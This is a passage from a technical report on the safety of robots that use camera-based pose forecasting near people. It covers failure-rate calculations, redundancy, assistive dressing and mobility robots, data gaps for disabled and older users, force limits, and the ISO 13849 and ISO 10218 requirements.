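The formula counts only contacts that follow a failed forecast. If the forecast is correct, the shield's proof rules out contact with a moving robot, provided that the brakes, timing and body dimensions are as assumed. A complete estimate would include a second term:

PFH_D = n × [P(F) × r_F + (1 − P(F)) × r_OK]

Here r_F is the probability of contact per check after a failed forecast, and r_OK is the probability after a correct one. If r_OK were only one in a trillion, the second term would be about 8.9 × 10⁻⁷. The two terms would then add up to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high for level d.

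*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports a similar effect in a model of automated driving. In some experiments, the assumed accident rate was a hundred or a thousand times higher after a perception failure than after correct detection. The rate after correct detection still had the greatest influence on safety, because perception failures were so rare. The accident rates were not measured, but the result is a reason to measure late computations and slow braking as carefully as forecast errors.

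### Confidence about the workplace

An α of 1 in 200,000 covers only the chance that the sample was unusually favourable, assuming that the robot will operate under the test conditions, with the same person, studio, cameras and distribution of positions around the arm. It does not measure how likely a workplace is to match those conditions.

The number of people tested matters more than the number of forecasts. If the network forecasts one worker in ten badly, as in the earlier example, the team has to test 29 randomly chosen workers to have a 95% chance of including at least one such worker.

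Uncertainty about whether the test represents the workplace can also account for most of the expected failure rate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the workplace differs so much from the test that the robot fails once in a thousand hours. This alone adds 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour to the expected rate, which is ten times the limit for level d, however low the measured rate was.

Operating experience can reduce this doubt. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, confidence after failure-free operation depends heavily on the confidence that was justified beforehand. In the example, a robot that fails on average once in a thousand hours has only a 5% chance of running for 3,000 hours, or about four months, without a failure. If a robot does run that long without failing, the probability that it fails this often drops from 1% to about 0.05%, and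 the contribution of this doubt to the expected failure rate drops to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The same four months are much less likely to reveal a rarer failure. A robot that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has a 74% chance of completing them without a failure. A trial period is therefore good at exposing frequent failures, but it provides little evidence that the failure rate is very low. A separate certified safety function has to protect people during the trial, and the team has to record every time the forecast alone would have failed.

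### Other attempts to calculate a failure rate

Other researchers have calculated failure rates for learned perception, and their results depend strongly on what they count as a failure. Baek and Kröger (2023), in *Safety Evaluation of Robot Systems via Uncertainty Quantification*, multiply the share of camera frames that violate a safety limit by the number of frames per hour. They treat every violation as a dangerous failure, without accounting for the chance of contact. At 30 frames per second, a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour then allows one violation in 108 billion frames.

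Baek and Kröger tracked a person with two depth cameras and estimated that the average uncertainty for the thighs was 23.6% of thigh length, or about 9 centimetres for a thigh 40 centimetres long. They conclude that the uncertainty of joint tracking must fall by at least a factor of 100. Their ranges have a confidence level of 95%, which leaves one value in 20 outside and gives almost no information about values as rare as one in 108 billion. Their result is useful mainly as a contrast to the calculation by Thumm and colleagues, in which the probability of contact accounts for nearly all of the reduction.

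The KoARob team combined three pose estimators with different designs and tested them on 1,100 labelled images of 10 people sorting parcels. None of the three located every joint to within half a metre. When the system kept the positions from all three, at least one was within 30 centimetres of the true position for every joint. The team described this as 100% reliability for a short test. But even if the images are independent, zero failures in 1,100 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.27% at 95% confidence. At the recordings' 10 images per second, a rate of 0.27% would mean about 100 failures an hour.

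Bermuth and colleagues acknowledge that certification requires a much longer test. The standard requires a mean time to dangerous failure of at least three years, and they propose to collect evidence for at least that long. Three years without a dangerous failure would give only 63% confidence that the system meets this minimum, and 95% confidence would take nine years without one. Even a system that met the minimum could have a rate of about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, 38 times the limit for level d.

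*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) multiplies an automated vehicle's rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision. It counts a distance error only if the car appears to have enough room but does not. Robot developers could apply the same rule by counting only the forecasts that place a person outside the protective separation distance when the person is actually inside it.

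An example from Oboril and colleagues used a research system that detects objects with laser sensors. In 1.4 hours of recordings, it had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Cars on the German highways in their data spent about a fifth of the time in a dangerous situation, so the model predicted one severe collision every 0.4 hours. Human drivers there have one about every 130,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues stress that a real car would have more sensors and therefore better perception.

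The team also counted each frame as a new situation. Counting the three misses as three events gives 2.3 hours between collisions instead of 0.4. Like the simulated placements around the robot, the model assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. The team's estimate of how fast people drive was also still changing, even with 150 hours of recordings. A robot team should likewise check that its estimate of where workers stand has stopped changing before it uses an exposure factor.

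### Combining two systems

Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. If a robot has two independent detection systems and is dangerous only when both fail in the same hour, each needs a failure rate of only 10⁻³ per hour to reach 10⁻⁶ together. Under the method of Gottschalk and colleagues, the team would have to test each system for about 3,700 hours (five months) without a failure, instead of 342 years.

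Neural networks often fail on the same inputs, however. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with different data, designs and starting values to classify small images, and the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.6. If each of two networks fails with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two networks each fail with probability p = 0.001 and their failures are independent, both would fail in one case in a million. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, both would fail in about 600 cases in a million, so the second network would compensate for fewer than half of the first one's failures.

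Special training reduced the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks less accurate. Using different sensors reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough to achieve the full reduction in test data. These were small image-classification tasks, so the value of 0.6 may not apply to pose estimators. For a robot, a laser scanner is likely to be a better second system than another network using the same cameras, because clothing or poor light that causes errors in both networks affects the scanner differently. The team still has to measure how often the two systems fail together before it multiplies their failure rates.

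## When touching the person is the task

A robot that pulls a sleeve up someone's arm, brings a spoon to their mouth or supports them while they walk has to protect them through limits on force, pressure and speed, because it cannot keep its distance. Laser scanners and safety shields keep a moving robot out of the space that a person could occupy. In dressing, the gripper travels a few centimetres from the skin, so a capsule around the forecast forearm would overlap the robot from the start, and the shield would never let it move. The forecast is used for planning instead, to help the robot move in ways that rarely reach the force, pressure and speed limits.

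The forecast is also harder to make because the robot's pull partly causes the person's movement. Liu, Han and Wang (2026), in *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation*, describe a two-armed robot that puts coats on people. They note that a user's arms may passively follow the garment or actively cooperate, so the same pull can produce different movements. Their system also simulates the cloth, since a sleeve that is already on restrains the rest of the coat. The simulation needs the person's body size and the coat's mass, stiffness and friction in advance.

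### Why stopping can injure

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021) applied two methods of hazard analysis to a robot that helps people dress. In one, the analyst considers what would happen if each step of the robot's software were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. This identified 105 hazards from robot errors. The other, an analysis of the user's actions, identified 41 more, including loss of balance, entanglement in the garment and sudden movements. Neither method covered harm to pets or relatives who enter the workspace, or slow harm such as growing dependence on a robot that helps too often.

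The paper also warns that emergency stops, which regulations often recommend to avoid collisions, can hurt someone whom the robot is dressing or helping to balance. The right response depends on the task and the moment within it. The responses in the table follow from the mechanics of each task, and a team would have to confirm them on its own device.

| Task | What a sudden stop can do | Safer first response |
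| --- | --- | --- |
| Dressing | The sleeve pulls on an arm that keeps moving | Follow the arm with little force |
| Feeding | The fork stays in the mouth while the head turns | Follow the head, then draw back slowly along the fork |
| Lifting | The person hangs in mid-air | Hold the load, then lower it slowly onto a bed or chair |
| Walking support | The person's weight carries on past the frame | Slow down gradually and keep bearing weight |
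| Rigid leg exoskeleton | A joint locks in mid-step and the wearer trips | Finish the step, then stand with both feet on the ground |
| Powered artificial leg | The knee locks or gives way under load | Support the weight until the wearer has shifted it to the other leg |

Giving way protects a person's arm when a robot is helping them into a sleeve, but would drop them if the robot were lifting them in a sling. An assistive robot therefore needs a defined fallback for every phase of its task, whereas a factory robot can often use the same stop throughout.

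The user may also be unable to pull away. An arm inside a sleeve cannot recoil freely from contact, and a paralysed arm cannot recoil at all, so a cautious team would apply the stricter factory limits for clamping throughout the task. People with reduced sensation may not notice that something is pressing on them.

### Accuracy for wheelchair users and people with amputations

*WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested a widely used pose estimator on 2,464 images of wheelchair users, collected from 84 online videos of everyday tasks and sports. The estimator was then trained further on 70,000 computer-generated images. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many people or joints the estimator finds with how accurately it places them.

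| Further training | Finding the person | Finding the person, strict match | Locating the joints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2 | 28.5 | 63.1 |
| Synthetic people without wheelchairs | 31.0 | 25.1 | 53.3 |
| Synthetic wheelchair users | 69.5 | 82.8 | 67.9 |

Most of the improvement was in finding the person, and missing a person is the most dangerous error in the hazard analysis. Adding more pictures of people without wheelchairs made the network worse. The test images showed only wheelchair users, so the scores measure how much the training helped but not how much less accurate the network is for wheelchair users than for people who walk. Huang and colleagues also reported results from the training stage with the best joint score, so the results are somewhat optimistic if they chose that stage using the test images.

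The share of ankles that the network placed correctly rose by 76%, but the share of hips fell by 19%, a loss that the average does not show. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the wheelchair hiding the hips. A robot that lifts someone out of a wheelchair needs to locate the hips more than the ankles.

To make the synthetic pictures, the team took movements from general motion data, fixed the legs to a model wheelchair and added small random rotations. Thirteen wheelchair users, all with spinal cord injuries, rated how easily and how often they would make each movement. Removing the lowest-rated tenth raised the joint score by only 0.3 points more than removing a random tenth. The interviews were more informative. One man without working abdominal muscles said he gets upright by propping his elbows on his knees. A forecasting network trained only on people who sit up with their trunk muscles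 would probably predict the wrong path for his arms.

The pictures also show bodies with four limbs. A network with a fixed skeleton can return a wrist or ankle position for a limb that does not exist, and a forecast would then include movement of that limb. Two wheelchair users with artificial legs told the team that the skeleton should match their bodies. They proposed a setting to mark where a limb ends, and one of them wanted to choose whether the skeleton includes the artificial part.

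### Tremor, spasticity and age

Smoothing motion data, a common step in the analysis of human movement, can remove the movements that matter for people with tremor. Huang and colleagues used a filter that suppresses anything faster than 5 cycles per second. Many tremors run at 4 to 12 cycles per second, so the filter removes much of a tremor along with the noise. A hand that shakes over a width of 2 centimetres at 5 cycles per second reaches 0.3 metres per second and completes two cycles within a 0.4-second forecast.

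Researchers have often used healthy people to stand in for patients. In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025) asked seven healthy participants to hold four arm postures typical of spasticity, the involuntary muscle tightness that can follow a stroke. An occupational therapist then pulled a sleeve up their arms with a device that measured force. The postures were realistic but the resistance was not, because a spastic muscle resists more strongly the faster it is stretched. A force limit from these trials may therefore be wrong for a patient, even if it suits a relaxed arm in a bent position.

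Older people are also missing from many tests. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 92% of people in American nursing facilities or receiving care at home need help with dressing, but its 12 test participants were 21 to 39 years old.

### People under blankets

A blanket hides most of the body from an ordinary camera. *Towards Accurate Cross-Domain In-Bed Human Pose Estimation* (2021) describes the SLP dataset, which contains recordings of 109 people in 45 poses each, lying on their back or either side. Researchers recorded every pose without a cover, under a thin sheet and under a thick blanket, using colour, depth and thermal cameras and a pressure mat. Only seven of the people were in a hospital setting. *In-Bed Human Pose Estimation from Unseen and Privacy-Preserving Image Domains* (2021) used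 the same dataset but left colour images of covered people out of its training pairs because those images contain less information.

Thermal cameras do better, because body heat shows through the cloth. *Seeing Under the Cover* (2019) used them to locate 98.0% of joints to within a fifth of a reference length on the body. If that length is a torso of half a metre, a joint could be 10 centimetres off and still count as located, which is a large error for a robot sliding an arm under someone's shoulder. The method failed when limbs lay close together and when the bed was still warm from a limb that had just moved. Leftover heat is a particular problem for motion prediction, because the error occurs just as the person changes position.

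The poses in SLP are also still, so a network cannot learn from them how people move under a blanket. *BlanketSet* (2022) provides 405 videos, about 2.8 hours, but its motion capture is only partly synchronised with the video, which limits how precisely it can be used to test forecasts. The review *In-Bed Pose Estimation* (2024) concludes that combining several kinds of sensor improves accuracy for covered people. It also calls for data from more age groups and body types, and for a common test, because current results depend on which people each team holds back for testing.

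### Dressing an arm that moves

Many dressing robots require the person to keep the arm still, which allows the software to record the whole arm before the sleeve covers it. Hao and colleagues dropped this requirement. They trained a network in simulation to choose the gripper's next movement from the visible parts of the arm and sleeve. They then trained it further on 192 real dressing attempts with eight people, adding the force at the gripper as an input.

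In the final test, 12 people made movements such as waving, using a phone or scratching their head while the robot pulled a long sleeve up one arm. Over 168 trials, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average. When people lowered the arm, the sleeve covered 60% of the whole arm and only 40% of the upper arm. Hao and colleagues suggest this was because the garment hid almost the entire arm and some people pulled the sleeve and gripper down harder than anyone had in the training data.

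In a separate simulation test, the sleeve covered 64% of the upper arm with the full method and 44% when the further training used vision without the force signal. An older method, which predicts the force of each movement and rejects those that would exceed a limit, reached 37%, about the same as the original network's 36%. Its force predictions depend on the same uncertain forecast of where the arm will be.

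The software in *Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the strip of bare arm closest to the edge of the sleeve instead of estimating the hidden part of the arm. It measures how this strip has moved since the robot planned its current movement and shifts the planned movement by the same amount, limiting each correction to avoid jerks. The network was trained only on people who kept still.

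Nine people tested the robot with three garments, making six kinds of movement once the sleeve was on the forearm. The correction helped most with a windbreaker, raising the share of the arm covered from 50% to 83%. When people reached out to take an object, coverage fell from 60% to 50%. Each method had only about six trials per kind of movement, so a single failure can change an average by 17 percentage points. In a further 150 trials, performance declined when the arm swung through 80 to 100 centimetres at 0.8 to 1 cycle per second. If those distances are the full width of the swing, the hand reaches at least 2 metres per second, the speed used in the usual worst-case model.

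### Cameras that watch the ground

A walking device's camera can point at the ground instead of the wearer's body. The software infers from the terrain what the wearer is about to do, such as climb a step, and adjusts its assistance. Tricomi, Mossini and colleagues (2022), in *Environment-based Assistance Modulation for a Hip Exosuit via Computer Vision*, tested this with a soft suit that assists the hips and a camera system that distinguishes three kinds of terrain. Accuracy was above 85% for each kind, so up to about one classification in seven could still be wrong. The seven participants were healthy and could probably cope with a badly timed push, but someone who needs the device to walk might fall.

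In one of their comparison conditions, the camera was switched off and the suit gave the same assistance at every step. The suit could fall back to this constant pattern without stopping if a monitor flags the camera as unreliable. A rigid exoskeleton is harder to protect because its joint movements have to fit the terrain. *Adaptive Gait Generation for Multi-Terrain Exoskeletons via Constrained Kernelized Movement Primitives* (2026) uses depth images to adapt each step to kerbs, slopes and obstacles. If the camera fails in front of a kerb, continuing with a flat-ground step can catch the foot. The exoskeleton instead has to finish the current step and stand still, so the software must detect the failure at least one step before the kerb.

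### Protections that do not need the camera

When a robot dresses someone, force sensing is the most useful complement to cameras because cloth blocks a camera's view but transmits a pull. However, the sensor registers nothing until the cloth is tight, and a low reading may mean that the sleeve is sliding smoothly or that the arm has slipped out of it. A sensor at the gripper also misses contact between the person and the rest of the robot, though a touch-sensitive skin can detect it.

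The robot stops at very different forces in the three dressing studies: 18 newtons for Hao and colleagues, 35 for Rafiq and colleagues and 120 for Sun and colleagues. In the training data that Hao and colleagues recorded, 95% of the forces were below 8 newtons, so a robot with a 120-newton limit would stop only long after something had gone wrong. Injury also depends on pressure. A pull of 35 newtons creates 17.5 kilopascals if the sleeve spreads it over 20 square centimetres of skin, and ten times as much if a seam concentrates it on 2 square centimetres.

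A force limit is not the highest force the person will experience, since the force keeps growing until the robot reacts:

F_peak = F_limit + k × (v_r + v_p) × t

Here k is the combined stiffness of cloth and arm, v_r and v_p are the speeds at which the robot and the person pull apart, and t is the reaction time. For illustration, if k is 500 newtons per metre, v_r is 0.05 metres per second, v_p is 0.20 metres per second and t is 0.1 seconds, the force can reach 27.5 newtons with a limit of 15. If the robot checks the force only once per decision, and each decision takes about a second, as in the system by Hao and colleagues, the same pull adds about 125 newtons before the robot reacts. The force check therefore has to run in its own fast loop.

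Compliant control reduces the force without waiting for an alarm. The gripper behaves as if a spring connected it to its target position. With a spring stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and a target never more than 9 centimetres ahead of the gripper, the pull cannot exceed 18 newtons. This works only if the target follows the person. Otherwise the spring stretches as the person's arm moves away.

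Rafiq and colleagues tested how a robot can recover from snags by deliberately trapping the cloth while it dressed two healthy members of their research group. When the force exceeded 35 newtons, the robot paused, let its arm go compliant and then followed one of two procedures. In 12 trials it asked the user to free the cloth, which resolved 25 of 31 snags; the user ended the task in the other six. In nine trials it backed off and tried again by itself, which resolved 20 of 23 snags within a time limit of about 40 seconds. Both methods took about seven seconds on average. The detailed log of one snag gives a recovery time of 3.0 seconds, but its timestamps show 5.4 seconds between the force limit and the restart.

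In three other trials, the user's only protection was an emergency stop button. The force rose to between 40 and 60 newtons before the users ended each trial. Two people are too few to establish safe limits, but the comparison is good evidence against relying on a person's reaction alone, whether the user or a carer holds the stop button. A carer is more useful for approving each phase, watching for distress and freeing the person afterwards. If the carer has to hold down a button for the robot to move, releasing it should trigger the fallback for that phase, not just freeze the motors.

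The robot can prevent errors by asking the user questions, such as whether their arm is in position before it pulls the sleeve past the elbow. But the users in these trials typed their answers into a chat program, which would be impossible for many people who need help with dressing. Voice or a large switch would suit more of them. Some people cannot judge the robot's plan or notice pain, so the robot should treat silence as a refusal and never use the user's consent to raise a force limit.

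### A sleeve caught under the elbow

Suppose a robot has pulled a sleeve up to a seated person's bent elbow. It predicts that the arm will straighten during the next second, so it moves the gripper up and outwards, along the line of a straight arm. The person instead lowers the elbow by 15 centimetres at 20 centimetres per second, and the edge of the sleeve catches under the elbow, where the cloth hides the snag from the camera. One of the failures in the tests by Hao and colleagues happened this way.

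The gripper moves at 5 centimetres per second, so it and the elbow separate at 25 centimetres per second. With the stiffness from the earlier example, the pull rises by 125 newtons per second and passes 15 newtons after 0.12 seconds. Suppose the image monitor raises its alarm after 0.2 seconds, because too little of the arm is visible. Both the force and camera readings lead to an alarm, but a robot that reacted only to the camera would let the pull reach 37.5 newtons, compared with 27.5 newtons for one that also reacted to force.

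The usual fallbacks for a bad forecast do not help here. The robot cannot continue on an earlier forecast, because that forecast was wrong, and it cannot stay outside a worst-case region around the elbow, because the gripper is already inside it. It can only hold, yield or withdraw.

Holding stops the gripper while the elbow continues to drop. By the end of the movement, the cloth would stretch by about 16 centimetres and, if nothing slipped, pull with a force of about 80 newtons, which is more than the users tolerated in the emergency-stop trials.

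**Withdrawing** moves the gripper back towards the hand to free the sleeve. But if the gripper withdraws at its normal 5 centimetres per second, the elbow still moves away from it at 15 centimetres per second, and the pull grows by 75 newtons per second. Withdrawing faster could yank the arm, especially since the robot does not know where the elbow is.

Yielding lets the gripper follow the arm, which reduces the force whichever way the arm moves. This allows time for a slow withdrawal but doesn't free the sleeve.

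Yielding is therefore the best first response unless the person is tired and has let the arm rest in the sleeve. In that case the force sensor also measures a strong pull, although nothing is stuck. An arm makes up about 5% of body weight, or 34 newtons for a 70-kilogram person, and a sleeve near the elbow can carry most of that weight. If the robot yields, the arm drops, which could injure a shoulder weakened by a stroke.

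Adding resistance does not solve this. To keep an arm that weighs 34 newtons from sinking faster than 10 centimetres per second, the gripper would have to resist so strongly that a deliberate movement at 20 centimetres per second would meet 68 newtons of resistance. The direction of the force helps a little, since weight pulls straight down and a snag usually pulls along the sleeve, but in this example the elbow is moving down too. A simpler remedy is to put a padded armrest just below the arm before the task starts, so that yielding is safe in both cases.

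The complete response could be:

1. Stop advancing and follow the arm until the force is below a low value, such as 5 newtons.
2. Tell the person what happened and ask whether they are in pain.
3. Move the gripper back a few centimetres towards the hand at low speed, and yield again if the force rises.
4. Continue only when the camera has found the elbow again.
5. If this fails, open the gripper, call the carer and only then move the robot away. A robot that returns to its starting position with the sleeve in its grip takes the arm with it.

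For step 4, a visible hand and shoulder can replace part of the missing information. If the upper arm and forearm have lengths a and b, and the shoulder and hand are a distance d apart, the elbow angle θ follows from

cos θ = (a² + b² − d²) / (2ab)

With upper arm and forearm lengths of 28 and 25 centimetres, a distance of 37.5 centimetres from shoulder to hand means the elbow is bent at a right angle, which would have shown the forecast of a straight arm to be wrong. The elbow can still be anywhere on a ring 37 centimetres across, because the arm can rotate around the line from shoulder to hand. A long sleeve often still covers the hand too, and then the robot has to rely on force measurements alone.

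### Calibrating the robot for one person

A region calibrated on a group can have poor coverage for one member. If 19 people's wrists always stay inside their regions and the twentieth person's wrist is outside in one forecast out of five, coverage across the group is still 99%. Someone who moves unusually is also likely to be the person who most needs the robot. This is the argument for calibrating on the individual user.

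A person's arm lengths, the comfortable range of each joint and the position of any amputation take minutes to measure and immediately improve plausibility checks. Hao and colleagues measured each participant's arm before the sessions. A therapist can also determine which forces are comfortable. Rafiq and colleagues plan to adjust their limits for groups such as older people and stroke patients.

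Statistical guarantees cost far more. One sleeve takes up to 80 seconds in the trials by Hao and colleagues, which is about 33 separate pieces of 2.4 seconds. Even if all were independent, collecting the 9,999 examples for a 99.99% region would take 303 dressings. But movements within one morning resemble each other, and a cautious team would count each dressing as one example:

| Target coverage | Smallest number of examples | Time at one dressing a day |
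| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 19 | 19 days |
| 99% | 99 | 3 months |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 27 years |

Even after 19 days, there is a 13.5% chance that the true miss rate of the 95% region is more than 10%, twice the target. Longer sessions are not a solution, because people move differently when they are tired. Most participants who recorded training data for Hao and colleagues had tired arms towards the end of sessions of up to an hour and a half.

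The way the person moves also changes. Tremor can vary with the time since the last dose of medicine, and strength can decline over months, so old recordings gradually stop representing the user. Discarding them keeps the calibration current but leaves even fewer examples.

A workable compromise is to start with regions and force limits from a group that includes people with similar impairments, then make them more cautious immediately when needed, based on the user's own data. A single bad miss justifies widening a region. Narrowing a region or raising a force limit should wait until there are data from enough separate days and a therapist or carer agrees. The robot will then be slower than necessary for some users during the first months. The force limits protect the person in the meantime, so a forecast with 95% coverage can still be useful for planning, as long as nobody treats it as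 the safeguard.

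## Which standards and laws apply

A robot that dresses a patient and a robot that hands parts to a factory worker may come under different rules even if they use the same cameras and neural network. Laws determine whether a company may sell or use a robot. Standards are technical documents written by expert committees, and companies usually follow them by choice. Inspectors and courts often treat standards as evidence of good practice. In the European Union, a machine that meets a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers.

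The robot's purpose and place of use determine where to start:

| Robot | Main safety standard | EU law | US law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm in a factory | ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2 | Machinery law | Workplace safety law |
| Walking robot in a factory | ISO 25785-1, in preparation | Machinery law | Workplace safety law |
| Care or household robot without a medical purpose | ISO 13482 | Machinery law | Consumer product law at home, workplace law for staff |
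| Robot that treats an injury or compensates for a disability | IEC 60601 series on medical electrical equipment | Medical Device Regulation | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules |

Which of the last two rows applies depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose. A dressing robot sold to people with paralysis after a stroke is probably a medical device, while the same hardware sold as a convenience could be a household appliance.

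Whoever puts the system together is usually responsible for its safety. ISO (2025) treats a robot arm on its own as partly completed machinery and avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the new edition of ISO 10218, because only a finished application can be validated as collaborative. An integrator who adds cameras and a forecasting network to a purchased arm therefore has to show that the combination is safe, even if the arm came with certificates.

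### Performance levels and architecture categories

For a performance level, ISO 13849-1 requires a low rate of dangerous failure and sets requirements for the control system's structure, its ability to detect its own faults, and the measures against design errors. The standard sorts structures into five categories, which the safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers explains in its guide to the 2015 edition (IFA, 2017). The 2023 edition reorganised the document but kept the categories.

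| Category | Structure | Effect of a fault | Highest possible level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | One channel | Can disable the safety function | b |
| 1 | One channel of components with a proven safety record | The same, but less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel, which separate equipment tests regularly | Can disable the safety function until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels | One fault never disables the function, but several undetected faults can | e |
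| 4 | Usually two channels with very thorough fault detection | Neither one fault nor a build-up of undetected faults disables the function | e |

A channel is a complete path from sensor to brakes. In a typical Category 3 system, two sensors send signals to two controllers, and each controller can cut motor power by itself.

Diagnostic coverage measures how well a system detects its own faults. Nix (2023), in *Safety of Machinery*, gives the formula from the 2023 edition:

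DC = λ_DD / λ_D

Here λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures and λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect. If a relay fails dangerously ten times in a million hours and the controller detects nine of those failures, the diagnostic coverage is 90%. Categories 2 and 3 require at least 60%, and Category 4 requires 99%.

The formula counts component failures, so it does not strictly apply to wrong forecasts. Applying it anyway gives the runtime monitor by Thumm and colleagues a coverage of about 0.5%, far below what engineers expect of a relay. The monitor removed 2 of the 436 forecasts that left a joint outside its region.

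### Why one camera pipeline cannot reach Category 3

In a pipeline where two cameras feed one computer, that computer finds the person's joints, forecasts their movement and passes the result to the shield. If a memory fault in the graphics card makes the computer return the same skeleton over and over, the robot plans around a position the person has left, and nothing else stops it. Category 3 does not allow a single fault to disable the safety function in this way. A lower failure rate would not make the pipeline meet Category 3, because the category describes what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur.

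Without separate test equipment, such a pipeline falls under Category B and can't get beyond level b. Category 1 would allow level c, but it requires components with a proven safety record, and IFA notes that microprocessors and other complex electronics generally do not qualify.

Triangulation needs both images and fails if either is wrong, so the second camera does not make a second channel. Running two networks on the same computer does not help either, because redundant software on a single set of hardware generally cannot tolerate a hardware fault, according to IFA.

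IFA mentions two ways to tolerate a single fault without two full channels. One is to use a component that cannot fail dangerously, which rules out a graphics card. The other is monitoring that reacts fast enough and has its own way of shutting the machine down. A team could add such monitoring to a vision system, but the monitor would need its own hardware, so the vision pipeline would not achieve Category 3 alone.

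Category 2 can reach level d with one channel, and it seems to suit a pipeline with a runtime monitor. The tests must cover every component of the channel. They must either run at least 100 times as often as the safety function has to act, or run immediately each time it has to act and leave enough time to stop the machine. If a worker steps into the robot's path 60 times an hour, the first option requires 6,000 tests an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. For level d, a detected fault must also bring the machine to a safe state and keep it there until someone repairs the fault.

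The part that evaluates the tests normally has to be outside the channel, for example in a separate watchdog circuit. IFA rejects test equipment that exists only as software and sends its own shut-off signal. The monitor by Thumm and colleagues runs on the same computer as the forecast, so it would not qualify as it stands. Having the system process a test image of a mannequin at a known distance every half second could reveal a frozen graphics card, but not that the network fails to recognise a worker in a raincoat.

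### What a second channel does to the forecast

Adding a laser scanner as the second channel may bring the system to Category 3, but if the scanner applies the worst-case motion model, the forecast no longer saves any space. Either channel can stop the robot, so the scanner stops it at the worst-case distance even when the forecast would allow it to come closer. The forecast is then back in the planning role.

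To keep the benefit, the second channel would also have to predict that the worker will stay away, using its own sensors, its own computer and a forecasting method that does not make the same mistakes. This is much harder to design than a duplicate relay, and a lower failure rate in one network doesn't remove the need for it. That difficulty is the strongest practical reason why a forecast rarely justifies a smaller safety distance.

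A safety function includes the controller and the brakes as well as the sensor, and the failure rates of these parts add up. The separately calibrated regions by Thumm and colleagues have an estimated failure rate of 9.49 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which leaves 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ for all the other parts before the total reaches the limit for level d. The single contactor in the earlier example fails dangerously about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. Adding it brings the total to 1.18 × 10⁻⁶, which is in the range for level c.

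### Faults that are the same in every copy

ISO 13849-1 distinguishes random failures, such as a worn contact, from systematic failures, which are caused by the design, the manufacture or the way people use the product. IFA explains that only a change to the design or process can remove a systematic failure. A network that misplaces the wrist of anyone wearing a reflective glove has a systematic fault. Every robot that runs the network will make the same mistake, and a second computer running it will not reveal the error because both computers will give the same wrong position.

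A low failure rate cannot compensate for a systematic fault. Part 3 of ISO's *Safety of machinery* series gives formulas for calculating failure rates, while the requirements on categories and software are in Part 1. According to ISO (2023), the 2023 edition of Part 1 adds a clause on software safety and an annex on avoiding faults when designing software. It also covers validation by analysis and testing, including whether the system still works in its intended environment.

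Such measures work well for ordinary programs, because a reviewer can compare each instruction with a written specification. They also apply to the code that runs a neural network, but most of the network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that no person chose. The closest equivalent to a specification is a description of the people, movements and lighting the network has to handle, and the closest equivalent to a code review is a check of whether the training and test data cover them. A team can do both, but ISO 13849-1 sets no pass criteria for either.

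### ISO 10218 and the level for each function

ISO replaced both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot arm and Part 2 the complete application. Under the 2011 edition, safety functions generally needed performance level d and Category 3. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the new edition largely drops this blanket rule and gives each safety function a default level. The default is c for an emergency stop. It is d for a protective stop, which a robot performs when someone comes too close, and for the reduced-speed limit of 250 millimetres per second.

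The designer can accept the default level or justify another with a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the list in Part 2 as informative, or not binding in itself, whereas ISO marks the annex on safety functions in Part 1 as normative, or binding. A forecast that determines when the arm must stop is part of the protective stop, so a team that uses one this way should plan for level d unless its risk assessment supports another level.

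For functions built into the robot, the new edition also accepts level d with a Category 2 design instead of Category 3, if the rate of dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*). The rate for the separately calibrated regions is more than twice this limit. The rate that Thumm and colleagues estimated for a single threshold, 1.92 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, is well below it, but the system would still need the independent test equipment that Category 2 requires.

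The new edition has lower requirements for very weak robots. A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kilograms, a top speed of at most 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons. These must be limits of the machine itself, so a stronger robot cannot qualify by being restricted in software. The safety functions of a Class I robot need only level b. A single-channel camera pipeline could in principle meet that level, but people need little protection from a robot this weak.

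Class I does not determine the level for the whole application. Ferraro and colleagues describe a protective stop that combines a robot function at level b with a gripper function at level c. If the designer does not know the failure rates, the combination counts as level b at most. A Class I arm that holds a knife may need a higher level, and the integrator would then have to add a separate safety function to reach it.

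The standard (ISO, 2025) does not cover medical uses, healthcare, lifting or transporting people, prosthetics and other aids for people with physical impairments, consumer products, or service robots that the public can approach. The introduction to Part 1 describes an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public and admits only working adults. A robot arm in a hospital pharmacy may meet that description if it packs medicine in a staff-only area, but not if it hands medicine to patients.

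### Standards for sensors that protect people

ISO 13855 sets the distance between a sensor and the machine. A separate series, IEC 61496, addresses whether the sensor detects people reliably, and it covers light curtains, laser scanners and some vision-based devices.

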